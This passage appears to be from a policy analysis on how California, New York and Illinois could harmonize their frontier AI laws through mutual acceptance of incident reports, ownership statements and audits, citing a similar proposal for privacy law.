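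States can also reduce duplication without Congress by accepting compliance with other governments' rules. All three frontier laws do this for some federal rules on incident reports, although PolicyRisk notes that New York would still want its own copy of each report. A separate bill before the Illinois General Assembly would treat a developer as meeting one of its requirements if the developer agreed to follow the European Union's safety rules or made a suitable agreement with a federal agency. The Buckeye Institute's *In Wake of Washington's Failure, States Must Lead on Data Privacy* (2023) made a similar proposal for privacy, urging states to harmonize their laws because Congress had failed to pass a privacy law.

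California, New York and Illinois could agree on one incident form with a 72-hour deadline, and New York could accept the ownership statement that developers file in Illinois. If California or New York later required audits, it could accept the Illinois audit instead of requiring a second. Developers would have one set of paperwork for all three states, and each state could still add a duty if it found a gap.
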